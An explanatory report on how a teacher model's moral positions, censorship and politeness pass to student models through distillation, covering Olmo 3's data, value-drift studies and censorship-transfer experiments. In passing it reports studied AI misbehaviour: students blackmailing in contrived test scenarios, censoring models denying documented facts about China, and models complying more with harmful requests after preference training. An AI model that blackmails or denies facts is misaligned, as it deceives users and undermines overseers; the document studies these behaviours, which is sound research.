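# How a teacher model's social norms pass to student models through synthetic training data

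## What does it mean for a student model to inherit social norms?

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train these models on trillions of words. People wrote nearly all of the training text for early models, but much of the text now used in the later stages of training comes from other language models, because it is cheap and can give a small model skills that a larger one has. This text also carries the habits of the model that wrote it, including what it treats as decent or improper, how warm its tone is, and which country it assumes by default.

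A *teacher model* writes the training text, and a *student model* trains on it. A *synthetic corpus* is a dataset written wholly or mostly by a model. A *social norm* is a shared expectation about what is right, polite or normal to say or do. Here, a language model's norms are regularities in its output, whether or not the model can hold expectations.

Training a student on a teacher's outputs is called *distillation*, an idea that *Who Taught You That?* (2025) credits to papers from 2006 and 2015. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) distinguishes two signals a teacher can supply. With soft labels, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word, which requires access to the teacher's internals. With hard labels, the student trains on text the teacher wrote, so anyone who can send the teacher a question can do it. Here, *distillation*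 means training on the teacher's text unless otherwise noted.

Distillation across companies and countries is now common and disputed. Wright's *What Is AI Model Distillation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of it, and that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba. Most commercial providers forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues.

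### From the teacher's answer to the student's update

Suppose a prompt reads, "A colleague has invited me to her wedding and I can't go. What should I write?" The student starts as a *base model*, which has learned from general text but has not been trained as an assistant. It might well continue the prompt with another question, as if both were posts on an advice forum. The developer therefore sends the prompt to a teacher. Suppose the teacher drafts a message that thanks the colleague twice, apologises, gives no reason for the absence, and proposes a present from the couple's gift registry.

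In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the student learns to reproduce that answer. Call the prompt x and the successive tokens of the answer (words or fragments of words) y₁, y₂ and so on. The student assigns a probability p to each token, given everything before it, and training adjusts the student's internal numbers to shrink this quantity:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …]

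The loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to the teacher's tokens. It weights all of these tokens equally, whether they solve the user's problem, apologise, or assume that a wedding has a gift registry. Because the student uses the same parameters for every prompt, training on answers about weddings also affects its answers on other topics. When a habit recurs across thousands of the teacher's answers on unrelated topics, each answer reinforces it.

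*Preference optimization* comes next in many recipes. The student now trains on two answers to one prompt, a better-rated y⁺ and a worse-rated y⁻. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ(β[log p(y⁺|x)/p₀(y⁺|x) − log p(y⁻|x)/p₀(y⁻|x)])

where p₀ is the student before this stage began, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the ratings count. Only the contrast between the answers matters. If both apologise, the apology largely cancels out; if only the better-rated one does, apologising becomes more probable. So a norm can enter at this stage through the writer of the answers or through whoever rated them.

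Reinforcement learning often follows. The student writes its own answers and receives a score for each, sometimes from a *judge model*, a model that scores or classifies other models' outputs. The judge's preferences can then shape the student even if the student never trains on text the judge wrote. It is unclear how much this last stage contributes to norms. Google DeepMind researchers found that most safety-relevant properties of the company's Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, not from reinforcement learning. This evidence covers only one model family, but it is a reason to examine the earlier stages most closely.

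### Who wrote the training data of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that say which models wrote their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) sets out the institute's recipe and shows how many ways a teacher model's text can enter a student's training. Olmo 3 comes in a Think version, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and an Instruct version, which answers directly. In the table, midtraining is a short, late phase of pretraining on selected text.

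| Stage | What a model wrote or judged | Which model |
|---|---|---|
| Midtraining | Rewrites of mathematical web pages | Qwen3 |
| Midtraining | Quiz questions made from Reddit threads | GPT-4o-mini |
| Midtraining | Reading questions on Wikipedia passages | Qwen2.5 32B |
| Midtraining | New reasoning traces for mathematics and code | GPT-4.1, o4-mini |
| Long-context training | Invented dialogues, debates and dinner parties about a document | OLMo 2 32B |
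| SFT (Think) | Most answers on mathematics, code and precise instructions | QwQ-32B |
| SFT (Think) | Answers to chat, safety and multilingual prompts | DeepSeek R1 |
| SFT (Instruct) | Replacements for answers by older GPT models | GPT-4.1 |
| Preference optimization | Better and worse answers in a pair | Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B |
| Preference optimization (Instruct) | Ratings of answers; follow-up turns in invented conversations | GPT-4.1 as judge; several writers |
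| Reinforcement learning | Scores for open-ended chat | Qwen3 32B |

Sources labeled "synthetic" supply about 57.5 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens. The share written by a model is somewhat lower, because 5 billion of those tokens come from Flan, which puts existing benchmark questions into templates. Most of this material is mathematics, code and quiz questions, which offer few opportunities to express social norms.

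A teacher's social norms have more opportunity to pass to the student during SFT. In the Olmo 3 7B Think model's corpus of 2.27 million examples, DeepSeek R1 answered the general chat and safety prompts, which number about 180,000, or 8 percent, as well as nearly 100,000 multilingual prompts. One Chinese model thus wrote most of the examples from which Olmo 3 Think could learn how to refuse, console or advise. The Instruct version starts from the Think version's SFT checkpoint and then trains on a corpus in which GPT-4.1's answers replaced older ones, so it learns manners from at least two teachers in succession.

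The Olmo team knew that teacher models leave traces in the data they generate. It deleted SFT examples that mentioned other developers, contained many Chinese characters, or had "Chinese political values" in the reasoning. Filtering out Chinese political values is itself a normative choice, and the recipe has no matching filter for American ones. The team also found that larger models write longer answers and that GPT judges prefer longer answers, so preference optimization makes a student wordier. For chat and multi-turn data, it kept only preference pairs whose answers differed by at most 100 tokens.

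*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tests whether model-written text in pretraining data can affect a model's later conduct. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, about 1 percent of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well under pressure. In test scenarios that offered a good and a bad action, this version chose the bad action 9 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent without those documents. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 9 and 34 percent. The experiment shows that such text can shape a model's conduct and that the effect can outlast later training. It is weaker evidence about assumptions that a teacher adds unasked, because the researchers requested documents with that message. Two Olmo 3 models wrote some of the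 documents, so the experiment is also a small example of one generation of models supplying text to the next.

### Three kinds of norm

The wedding message contains all three kinds of social norms. *Moral and political assumptions* are about what people should do or support. Another teacher might have suggested inventing a family commitment to spare the colleague's feelings, which would treat a white lie as acceptable. *Politeness conventions* govern how something is said, such as the message's two expressions of thanks and its apology for declining the invitation. *Cultural defaults* are the settings, customs or values that a model assumes when the prompt names none. The registry is an example, since the user never mentioned a country and guests in many places bring cash in an envelope.

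These kinds can pass to a student separately from one another and from ability. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) had several teachers answer identical prompts. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark but produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a middling teacher produced the best, at 22.8. Yet each student's typical reasoning length was close to its own teacher's. Reasoning length is a trait of style, far from a moral view, but the result shows that a student can fail to pick up its teacher's skill and still pick up something else.

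### Inheritance as a causal claim

*Inheritance* is a change in a student model's norms caused by which teacher wrote its training text. The text may state the norm, display it without stating it, or have no visible connection with it, as in what researchers call subliminal learning. Because a student can resemble its teacher without having inherited anything, identifying inheritance requires a comparison with a *control student*, which is the same base model trained on the same prompts but with a different teacher's answers.

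Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* gives a clear example of this design. The researchers took 10,000 prompts from the Olmo 3 corpus and fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on four sets of answers: those already in the corpus, and new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then measured date confusion (doubting that the year is 2026), blackmail in a contrived test scenario, and negative emotion after a user repeatedly calls the model wrong. Date confusion and blackmail persisted only with Gemini's answers, while negative emotion hardly depended on the teacher. These behaviours are not social norms in the ordinary sense, although the blackmail test comes close to measuring a moral one, so it is mainly the paper's method that applies to studying social norms.

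A student can seem to have inherited a norm from its teacher when both learned it from web text. If English-language wedding pages keep mentioning registries, for example, both models may have learned the custom there. Comparing the student with a control student built on the same base model removes this effect, because the control will show the custom too. However, *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports that most leading models may already have been distilled from one another. If the control teacher was distilled from the same models as the teacher, it may share the norm under study, and the comparison will then underestimate inheritance. The paper uses the student's own base model as its reference, which works for identifying a teacher. The base model would be a poor substitute for the control student when measuring norms, because the difference between it and the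 student includes every effect of fine-tuning, even those that don't depend on who wrote the answers.

The prompts in the training data can also change a student in ways that look like inheritance from the teacher. Ten thousand requests for help with apologies would probably make any student more apologetic. In the Google DeepMind experiment, negative emotion fell when the researchers switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's, whichever model answered them. *A balloon effect* (2026) compares pairs of teachers that differ in which of two animals they favour. In the warbler–slug pair, both students became less likely to name the warbler, by 1.1 to 1.4 units of log-probability, and differed little from each other. A researcher who looked only at the slug teacher's student would have concluded that the teacher had passed on its preference. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026)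 found that both the prompts and the teacher affected the traits that synthetic data passed to its students.

Finally, a student may call itself by the teacher's name without having inherited the teacher's norms. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) documents models from other developers that introduce themselves as Claude or GPT. But whether a student uses the teacher's name is poor evidence of whether it inherited the teacher's norms. A model can hallucinate a name, and Phi-4, whose developers set out to distil GPT, did not show the most identity confusion in that study's test, perhaps because they had curated the identity data. *STEMMA* (2026) tested a range of models with adversarial questions about identity, and the attacks' success rate varied from 0 to 82 percent. Developers can also remove the names from training data and keep the rest, as *On Data Engineering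 for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) did with "identity leaks" in text by DeepSeek-V3.2.

A control student is not enough to settle this case, because the name came from the teacher's text. A student that has learned to call itself Claude might draw on what web pages say about Claude and pick up manners that the teacher's answers never displayed. Removing names from both corpora before training would show whether the difference remains without them.

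Researchers can use a stricter control when they implant the trait themselves. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) pairs each teacher that has the trait with a twin that lacks only that trait. No such twin exists for a commercial model that acquired its norms in ordinary training. Replacing Gemini with Kimi as the teacher changes many features at once, so the comparison can show that the teacher mattered but not which of its features did.

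### The transfer fraction

To express how much passed, let t be the teacher's score on some test of a norm, c the control student's and s the student's. The *transfer fraction* is

(s − c) / (t − c)

the share of the gap between control student and teacher that the student closes. Suppose, in an invented case, that the teacher advises against a made-up excuse in 80 percent of test prompts, the control student in 30 percent and the student in 60 percent. The fraction is (60 − 30)/(80 − 30) = 0.6. A value of 0 means that the choice of teacher made no difference, and 1 means that the student matches its teacher.

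The value can exceed 1. In the Google DeepMind experiment, students blackmailed more often than the teachers whose answers they had trained on, though they showed date confusion less often than those teachers. A student is a different model with its own pretraining, so it may lack whatever limits the behaviour in its teacher. The value can also be negative, as in one comparison in *A balloon effect*, where students of the raven teacher shifted towards the snail.

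The fraction is unreliable when t is close to c. If the teacher scores 32 percent and the control student 30, a student at 34 gets a fraction of 2 and a student at 29 gets −0.5. With 400 test prompts, each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so both fractions are noise magnified by a small denominator. The difference s − c is safer to use in such cases.

The transfer fraction also depends on the choice of control teacher. If a different control teacher had produced a student at 50 percent instead of 30, the student in the first example would have a transfer fraction of 0.33, even though its answers would be the same.

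## Does a student take on its teacher's moral and political positions?

When asked whether a country should stop immigration, a model can support the idea, oppose it or decline to take a side. Fine-tuning changes which of these it does, sometimes within the first tenth of training. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked such changes across hundreds of public questions in *Value Drifts*, but the datasets they compared differ in more than the teacher. Experiments on political censorship test the teacher's influence more directly, because a student has few other sources from which to learn to deny the same facts. One found strong inheritance and another found none, but their designs differ enough that both results could be right.

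### Scoring a position

Bhatia and colleagues built their test from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts on matters of value from people in 75 countries. They grouped the prompts by subject, chose 11 subjects on which people clearly disagree, and removed questions that ask only for a fact, such as the current immigration rate. They drew 50 questions from each subject, 550 in all. The subjects include abortion, the death penalty, climate policy, religion, family life and working conditions.

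The student answers every question five times. GPT-4o reads each answer and gives a probability that it supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The average of these probabilities over all answers on topic T is the student's position on T:

v(T) = [p(support), p(neutral), p(oppose)]

The three numbers add up to 1. *Drift magnitude* is how far one of them moves during a stage of training, so a rise in p(neutral) from 0.30 to 0.68 would be a drift of 0.38. *Drift time* is the share of the stage that passes before the number gets close to its high or low point.

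The labels seem dependable. Two of the researchers checked 100 of them and agreed with 92 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93 percent of 25,000 answers. The meaning of a label is less certain, because "neutral" covers both a balanced discussion of immigration and a refusal to discuss it, which are quite different things for a student to learn.

### WildChat and Alpaca

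The students were four base models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. The researchers fine-tuned each of them on two popular datasets. WildChat consists of conversations between real users and, according to the study, GPT-3.5. For Alpaca, an older OpenAI model called text-davinci-003 wrote both the tasks and the answers, starting from 175 human-written examples. Both datasets are meant to teach a model to follow instructions, not to teach it politics.

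Training on WildChat and Alpaca still shifted the models' positions. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral score of the 3-billion-parameter Llama model by 0.38, and the shift was essentially complete after 9 percent of training. Alpaca changed the same model's neutral score by only 0.01 but raised its support for immigration by 0.15. Across the other base models and topics, WildChat also produced more neutrality and Alpaca more support.

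In each case the student moved towards its training data. When the researchers also scored the training examples closest in meaning to the test questions, 72.3 percent of those from WildChat were neutral and 67 percent of those from Alpaca were supportive.

Training on WildChat took about 6,000 steps at the study's settings, and the researchers saved the model every 500, so 9 percent is roughly the first point where they could have seen the shift. It may have happened sooner. However, 9 percent of that training run covers about 69,000 conversations, more than the whole of Alpaca.

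### Does the teacher explain the difference?

One could read these results as inheritance, with one group of students acquiring GPT-3.5's caution and the other text-davinci-003's readiness to agree. Bhatia and colleagues lean towards this reading for WildChat. Of the 500 neutral WildChat conversations they examined, 62 percent were refusals, which they trace to GPT-3.5, and 38 percent were balanced discussions. If the sample is representative, about 45 percent of WildChat's examples on these topics are refusals. Much of what the Llama student learned about immigration may therefore have been to avoid the subject, which is a social norm about what an assistant ought to discuss rather than a view about immigration.

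The study can't separate the teacher's effect here from the effect of the prompts. Whether a model refuses depends partly on the question, and WildChat's users wrote their own questions, including opinionated political ones. Alpaca's prompts are mostly tasks. A hypothetical request to list three benefits of immigration, for example, would produce an answer that counts as support whichever model wrote it. WildChat is also more than five times as large as Alpaca. Because the prompts, teacher and dataset size all differ, neither group of students can serve as a control for the other.

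Having text-davinci-003 answer WildChat's prompts and GPT-3.5 answer an equal number of Alpaca's would help show whether the students' neutrality comes from the teacher, the prompts, or both.

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels, 2026) provides some evidence that a student's values can shift without a change in its teacher. *Where do LLM values come from*, a longer account of the same study, describes fine-tuning an Olmo model on only the "safer" half of WildChat. The model moved further towards safety-related values than it did after training on the full dataset. Both runs used answers from the same set, so the selection of examples was enough to make the difference.

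*Value Drifts* shows that students from two model families take on the stances in their fine-tuning data, even when nobody chose the data for its stances. A teacher whose answers lean one way across many prompts should therefore shift its students' stances in that direction. It remains unknown how much of the 0.38 is due to GPT-3.5.

### Why preference training often changes little

Bhatia and colleagues next trained their fine-tuned students with three preference optimization methods, DPO, PPO and SimPO, using 60,908 pairs of answers from each of two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. PPO trains a separate model to predict the ratings, then rewards the student for answers that score well and penalizes it for moving away from its starting point. SimPO resembles DPO but doesn't compare the student with its earlier version, and it stops increasing the better answer's lead once that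 lead reaches a set margin.

The WildChat-trained Llama student's position on abortion hardly changed under any of the three. The researchers scored the stance of both answers in each preference pair and found that most pairs were nearly identical. The answers differed mainly in length, tone and style. Since whatever two answers share largely cancels out in the DPO loss, the researchers concluded that the students had little contrast in values to learn from.

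The study's description of drift from standard preference data as "minimal to no" slightly understates the drift it measured. With UltraFeedback, SimPO raised support for climate action by 0.27 and support for immigration by 0.18. The immigration figure is larger than the 0.15 that Alpaca produced during supervised fine-tuning.

To find out whether the data or the methods were responsible for the small effects, the researchers made their own pairs. Qwen2.5-72B wrote two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. One group of students trained with the supporting answers marked as better, and another with the labels reversed. DPO now had a large effect:

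| Topic and method | Drift towards support when supporting answers won | Drift towards opposition when opposing answers won |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, DPO | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Abortion, DPO | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Immigration, SimPO | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Immigration, PPO | 0.00 | 0.08 |

Bhatia and colleagues attribute the contrast between methods to the mathematics of each loss. That may be right, but DPO also ran at a learning rate 20 times higher than the other two methods. The ranking of the methods is therefore less certain than the main finding that preference data with a real difference in values can substantially shift a model's positions. Because one model wrote every answer in these pairs, it was the labels that put the students on opposite sides, which suggests that whoever rates the answers at this stage can matter more than whoever writes them.

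### Olmo's values at each stage

The study of Olmo complicates the idea that supervised fine-tuning sets a model's values and preference training doesn't change them. Sun and colleagues tested Olmo 3 7B as a base model and after each later stage of training. Their test has 43,960 queries, each of which implicitly sets two of 265 values against each other. A judge model rates Olmo's answer from strong opposition to strong favour for each value, and the value with the higher rating wins. A statistical model similar to a chess rating system then ranks the values from these results.

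Olmo's ranking of values changed most during the Instruct version's supervised fine-tuning and during DPO. Fine-tuning raised safety-related values, such as age-appropriateness and sensitivity to trauma. DPO then lowered them and raised others, such as luxury and sexual freedom. The final stage, reinforcement learning, changed the ranking least.

Most of the DPO shift seems to reflect Olmo refusing less often. The answer that most favours "intellectual property rights" in this test, for example, is often a refusal to copy something, so a model that refuses less will score lower on that value even if its treatment of copyright has not otherwise changed. The researchers could predict the changes from the preference data alone, before any training, with a rank correlation of 0.741, and they suspect that their method mainly picked up Olmo's falling tendency to refuse. They also wrote a version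 of the test in which no model answer should be a refusal. Safety-related values still tended to move together in that version, though less strongly, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation.

A separate analysis of the same preference data by the company Goodfire also found that the data made Olmo comply more with harmful requests. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) reports that preference training also made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. The fan fiction result looks more like a general loosening of what the model will agree to write than a moral position.

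Fewer refusals may also explain the drifts that SimPO and PPO produced on UltraFeedback in *Value Drifts*. Nearly all the support those students gained on immigration and climate came from the neutral category, which includes refusals, so a student that merely stopped refusing would show the same pattern. Neither study includes a control student with a different teacher, so they are better evidence of when a model's positions change than of whose positions it ends up with.

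### Censorship as a test of the teacher

Censorship makes the teacher's influence easier to identify. Many models express support for immigration, so a student could have learned that position from many sources. Far fewer models deny well-documented events at Tiananmen Square. If a student that didn't deny them before starts to do so after training on a censoring model's answers, the teacher is the most likely source.

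Censorship is also an unusual norm, because developers train it in deliberately and it produces false statements of fact. Most moral assumptions are milder and don't concern facts. A result about censorship therefore shows that political norms can pass to a student, but it is a poor guide to how much of a milder norm would pass.

Researchers began studying this question soon after DeepSeek released R1. *R1dacted* (2025) documented censorship in R1, compared R1 with the smaller models DeepSeek had distilled from it, and studied whether distillation could be used to transfer the censorship deliberately. In *Open Distillation of Hereditary Traits* (2026), Conmy studied what happens when nobody intends a transfer and the training prompts have almost nothing to do with China.

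Conmy's teacher model was Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model that either refuses questions about Tiananmen and the Uyghurs or answers them with the claims of state media. His test used 90 questions from Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), who use censored Chinese models to study dishonesty that arose in real products instead of in the laboratory. An honest answer to any of these questions conflicts with the Chinese Communist Party's line. Each question comes with a set of documented facts, and a judge model counts how many of them an answer actively denies. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44 percent of the facts.

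Conmy first tried the base version of Qwen3.5-9B as the student, but it already censored before any fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. Conmy therefore switched to Llama-3.2-3B, an American base model that denied only about 1 percent of the facts. Other evidence suggests that Qwen3.5-9B is not the only base model with this problem. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains one model to reproduce another's internal activity on harmless text, then looks for topics where the imitation fails. China-sensitive politics stood out more than any other group of topics for the Qwen2.5 base model, and ranked in the top 5 percent for an early DeepSeek base model.

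He then had Qwen3.5-9B answer 20,000 prompts drawn from the same mix as Olmo 3's fine-tuning corpus, and trained the Llama model on the answers. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as China-sensitive, and he removed them. The student still denied about 35 percent of the facts.

### How much of the 35 percent comes from Qwen?

Using the base model in place of a control student, the transfer fraction is (35 − 1)/(44 − 1), or about 0.8. This probably overstates the teacher's influence, because the base model is a poor substitute for a control student. Any fine-tuning that teaches a 3-billion-parameter model to answer confidently will also teach it to be confidently wrong sometimes, which could explain part of the rise from 1 to 35 percent.

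Ordinary errors probably don't account for most of the rise, though. A second, properly controlled experiment by Conmy supports the view that the teacher matters. He wrote 660 synthetic prompts about China and added them to the original 20,000. Qwen3.5-9B answered the new prompts in one version of the corpus, and Gemma 3 27B, which is honest on these subjects, answered them in the other. The rest of the corpus stayed the same.

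The student denied about 48 percent of the facts when trained on Qwen's answers to the added prompts, slightly more than its teacher, and about 5 percent when trained on Gemma's. The two corpora differ only in which model answered 3 percent of the prompts, so the 43-point gap is inheritance in the sense defined earlier. It is the clearest measurement of a political norm passing from teacher to student in the work described here.

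But the two experiments support different conclusions. The one with the added prompts shows that a student readily learns censorship from a small number of answers that contain it, as one would expect from supervised fine-tuning. The one with the original 20,000 prompts suggests that censorship also passes through answers on other subjects, which is less expected. The evidence for this is weaker because it rests on the comparison with an untrained base.

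It also depends on what the classifier was looking for. An answer about protest, policing or the duties of citizens may express much of Qwen's politics without mentioning China. Casademunt and Anton de la Fuente have begun follow-up experiments, which Conmy notes may suggest that more general political content causes the transfer. If so, the text did express the norm, but on topics that nobody thought to check. So far, the only published account of these experiments is a remark in Conmy's post, without figures.

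### A finance model that stayed the same

In July 2026 the American company CTGT reported the opposite result in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The company used DeepSeek V4 Flash to teach financial reasoning to GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and then tested the student for Chinese censorship.

Yu and colleagues' well-designed test pairs each China-sensitive question with a similar one about another country, for 152 pairs in all. Without the pairing, an evasive answer about Tiananmen could mean that the model censors Chinese politics or that it avoids discussing massacres in general. The test matches Tiananmen with South Korea's Gwangju massacre, forced labour in Xinjiang with cotton picking in Uzbekistan, and a freeze on deposits at banks in Henan with the Cyprus bail-in. Four judge models from different American companies score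 each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The *matched gap* is the score on the China-sensitive question minus the score on its paired question.

One pair of questions illustrates what the gap measures. Asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward, DeepSeek V4 Flash blamed the weather and poor management and declined to give a death toll. Asked about the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine, it named Stalin and forced collectivisation and put the dead at three to five million. Its student, asked about the Great Leap Forward famine, described collectivisation, the People's Communes and inflated grain quotas.

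On the 76 pairs about core political topics, the teacher's matched gap was 45.45 points, compared with 0.43 for the untouched GPT-OSS-120B and −1.39 for the student taught by DeepSeek. CTGT also trained a version of GPT-OSS-120B on its own corrected reasoning. That version is a fair control student, and its gap was 0.26. The transfer fraction is therefore (−1.39 − 0.26)/(45.45 − 0.26), or about −0.04, which is effectively zero.

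The other 76 pairs concern politically significant economic events. The pooled results imply that the teacher's gap on these was much smaller, around 19 points, and that the untouched model and the DeepSeek-taught student both had gaps of around 7. Since the untouched model had a gap without having a Chinese teacher, these pairs seem less evenly matched. The student was still no more censored than the model it started from.

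### Why the results differ

| | Conmy | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
| Student at the start | Llama-3.2-3B, a base model | GPT-OSS-120B, a finished assistant |
| Training prompts | 20,000 on general subjects | 220 on finance |
| Measure | Share of documented facts denied | Matched gap in censorship score |
| Teacher's score | About 44% | 45.45 points |
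| Student's score before training | About 1% | 0.43 points |
| Student's score after training | About 35% | −1.39 points |

The training data is the most obvious difference. In the Hacker News thread *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, Gorlla (posting as cgorlla) explains that the method finds the point where the student's reasoning goes wrong, inserts a hint, and trains the student on the next 100 tokens of the corrected continuation. A commenter there quotes the report as counting 176 such examples, which would total less than 18,000 tokens. In another of Conmy's experiments, the teacher's answers to 20,000 prompts totaled 18 million tokens. By this rough estimate, Conmy's student was trained on about a thousand times as much of its teacher's text, which also covered a far wider range of subjects.

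Several commenters objected that the result was inevitable, since corrections to option-pricing problems leave no room for views on Tiananmen. CTGT replied that it wanted to know whether censorship would pass through unrelated data, and that most businesses do this kind of narrow training. Both sides have a case. The experiment answers a question that banks ask, but the title of Gorlla's post makes a claim about distillation in general, which 176 finance examples can't support.

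Narrow training can change a model's values. In the longer account of the Olmo study, fine-tuning a Llama model on finance, medical or sports data noticeably changed its value ranking. Those datasets came from research on how narrow training can misalign a model, whereas CTGT's data contained ordinary calculations. What the finance text expresses probably matters more than its topic.

The students also had very different prior training. Conmy's had never been trained as an assistant, so Qwen's answers were its only examples of how to respond to a question. OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-120B, which answered questions about Chinese history openly, and Yu and colleagues gave it nothing that would push it away from those answers. A student already trained as an assistant can still pick up a teacher's behavior, as when blackmail passed from a Gemma teacher to a chat-trained Nemotron model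 in Conmy's work, but the new training has to overcome existing habits.

Another explanation, from Gorlla, is that the teacher and student had different base models, and hidden transfer usually requires a shared one. This can't be the full explanation, because Conmy's student changed a great deal even though Qwen and Llama don't share a base model either.

The two measures could give different results for the same student. Conmy's counts false denials about China and has no matching questions about other countries, so a small model that gets history wrong everywhere would look censored. CTGT's matched gap removes that problem but would miss a student that had become evasive about every government's crimes, because its scores on both kinds of question would rise together. That didn't happen with the DeepSeek-taught student, whose raw scores on both stayed close to the untouched model's. Asking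 Conmy's student the matched questions would show how much of its 35 percent is specific to China.

The language of a test also affects its results. Conmy found that MiniMax M3, another Chinese model, was surprisingly honest in English but censored far more when he translated the questions into Mandarin. A student of such a teacher could inherit the censorship and still pass a test in English.

### CTGT's interest and the wider claim

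CTGT has a commercial interest in showing that distillation is safe. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the company sells distilled models, that it built this one with financial services in mind, and that Gorlla has been in touch with US officials about the findings. But Semafor also reports that the models CTGT ships to customers don't use Chinese models, and the company's version trained without DeepSeek did equally well on the finance test. CTGT has also published its questions, scoring rules and code, so others can repeat the test.

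The study covers only one teacher and one student, as Semafor points out, which is too few to support Semafor's suggestion that the findings undercut the US government's fear of Chinese political influence. Gorlla expects that censorship is most likely to pass when both the teacher and the student's base model are Chinese, and CTGT plans to test a Qwen base next. Conmy's difficulty with the Qwen base suggests that the results will be hard to interpret unless CTGT first measures how much the base already censors.

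CTGT's result is reassuring for a company that wants to improve an existing American assistant at a narrow task. But an assistant built from a base model is closer to Conmy's student. One example is Olmo 3 Think, which learned to handle chat and safety prompts from the censored DeepSeek R1. Its developers filtered for Chinese political values, but that may not have been enough, since Conmy's student kept denying facts after he had removed every example flagged as China-sensitive. Olmo 3 and both sets of test questions are public, so someone could check whether the same thing happened to Olmo 3 Think.

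## How do politeness and manner of speaking pass to the student?

Every answer in a synthetic corpus has a tone, a degree of confidence and some way of treating the reader. A student model is trained on its teacher's manner of speaking even if the corpus contains no questions about a particular topic, such as Tiananmen Square, so it is likely to inherit that manner. Researchers have measured what teachers write in some detail, but they know much less about how much of it students keep.

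Most of this research starts from Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's theory in *Politeness: Some Universals in Language Usage* (1987). Its central idea is *face*, the public self-image that people try to protect. People want others to like and approve of them (positive face) and to act without interference (negative face). Requests, criticism and refusals threaten one or the other, so speakers soften them. *Positive politeness* builds rapport through compliments or interest in the other person. *Negative politeness* avoids imposing, through hedges, apologies and indirect phrasing. Speakers can also hint or be blunt.

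The amount of softening depends on the weight of the threat:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between the two people, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act counts as in their culture. As their sum, W, rises, the theory predicts that speakers will move from bluntness to positive politeness, negative politeness, hints, and finally silence. If each term is scored on an invented scale from 1 to 5, asking a sister for a pen might weigh 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and asking a new manager for a week off might weigh 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Two cultures can share the formula but weigh the same request differently because they give its terms different values.

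### Declining a dinner invitation

Suppose a neighbour says, "Come and eat with us tonight," and the guest has other plans.

With positive politeness, the guest might answer, "I'd have loved to. Your stew is the best on the street! Come to us on Friday instead?" The compliment and the invitation in return show that the guest likes the neighbour's company.

A guest using negative politeness might answer, "That's so kind. I'm terribly sorry, but I'm afraid I can't tonight. I couldn't put you to the trouble anyway." The guest apologises, hedges and treats the invitation as a burden on the neighbour.

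The third convention is *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean literally what they say. The guest says, "You're very kind, but I couldn't possibly trouble you," whether or not they intend to come. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) lists declining an invitation before accepting it among the expected steps. For offers of food, *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes a guest who refuses twice and accepts the third time. Someone who really can't come has to keep declining, warmly, after a willing guest would have accepted.

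"I couldn't trouble you" is therefore a refusal under one convention, but under another it invites the host to offer again. A student that had learned only the first convention would take an Iranian guest's polite refusal of food as final.

### What models write when people would build rapport

Zhao and Hawkins (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, gave 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) the same short scenarios. In one, a character has just given a presentation and asks another character how it went. Each scenario includes the second character's real opinion, rated from zero to three hearts, and most also include that character's goal, which is to be informative, kind, or both. Participants and models then wrote the second character's reply in their own words.

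Zhao and Hawkins had two other models label the 1,248 replies by politeness strategy, then corrected the labels by hand where necessary. People and models both built more rapport as the performance got better. People also hedged less, but the models kept using negative politeness even when the speaker had loved the presentation. The difference was statistically clear but small, at 0.023 on a measure where 0 means identical mixes of strategies.

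A second group of 156 people compared the replies in pairs and preferred the model's reply to the human's 66 percent of the time. The replies they preferred didn't differ significantly from the others in their mix of strategies. So preference optimization on ratings like these probably wouldn't teach a student to hedge less.

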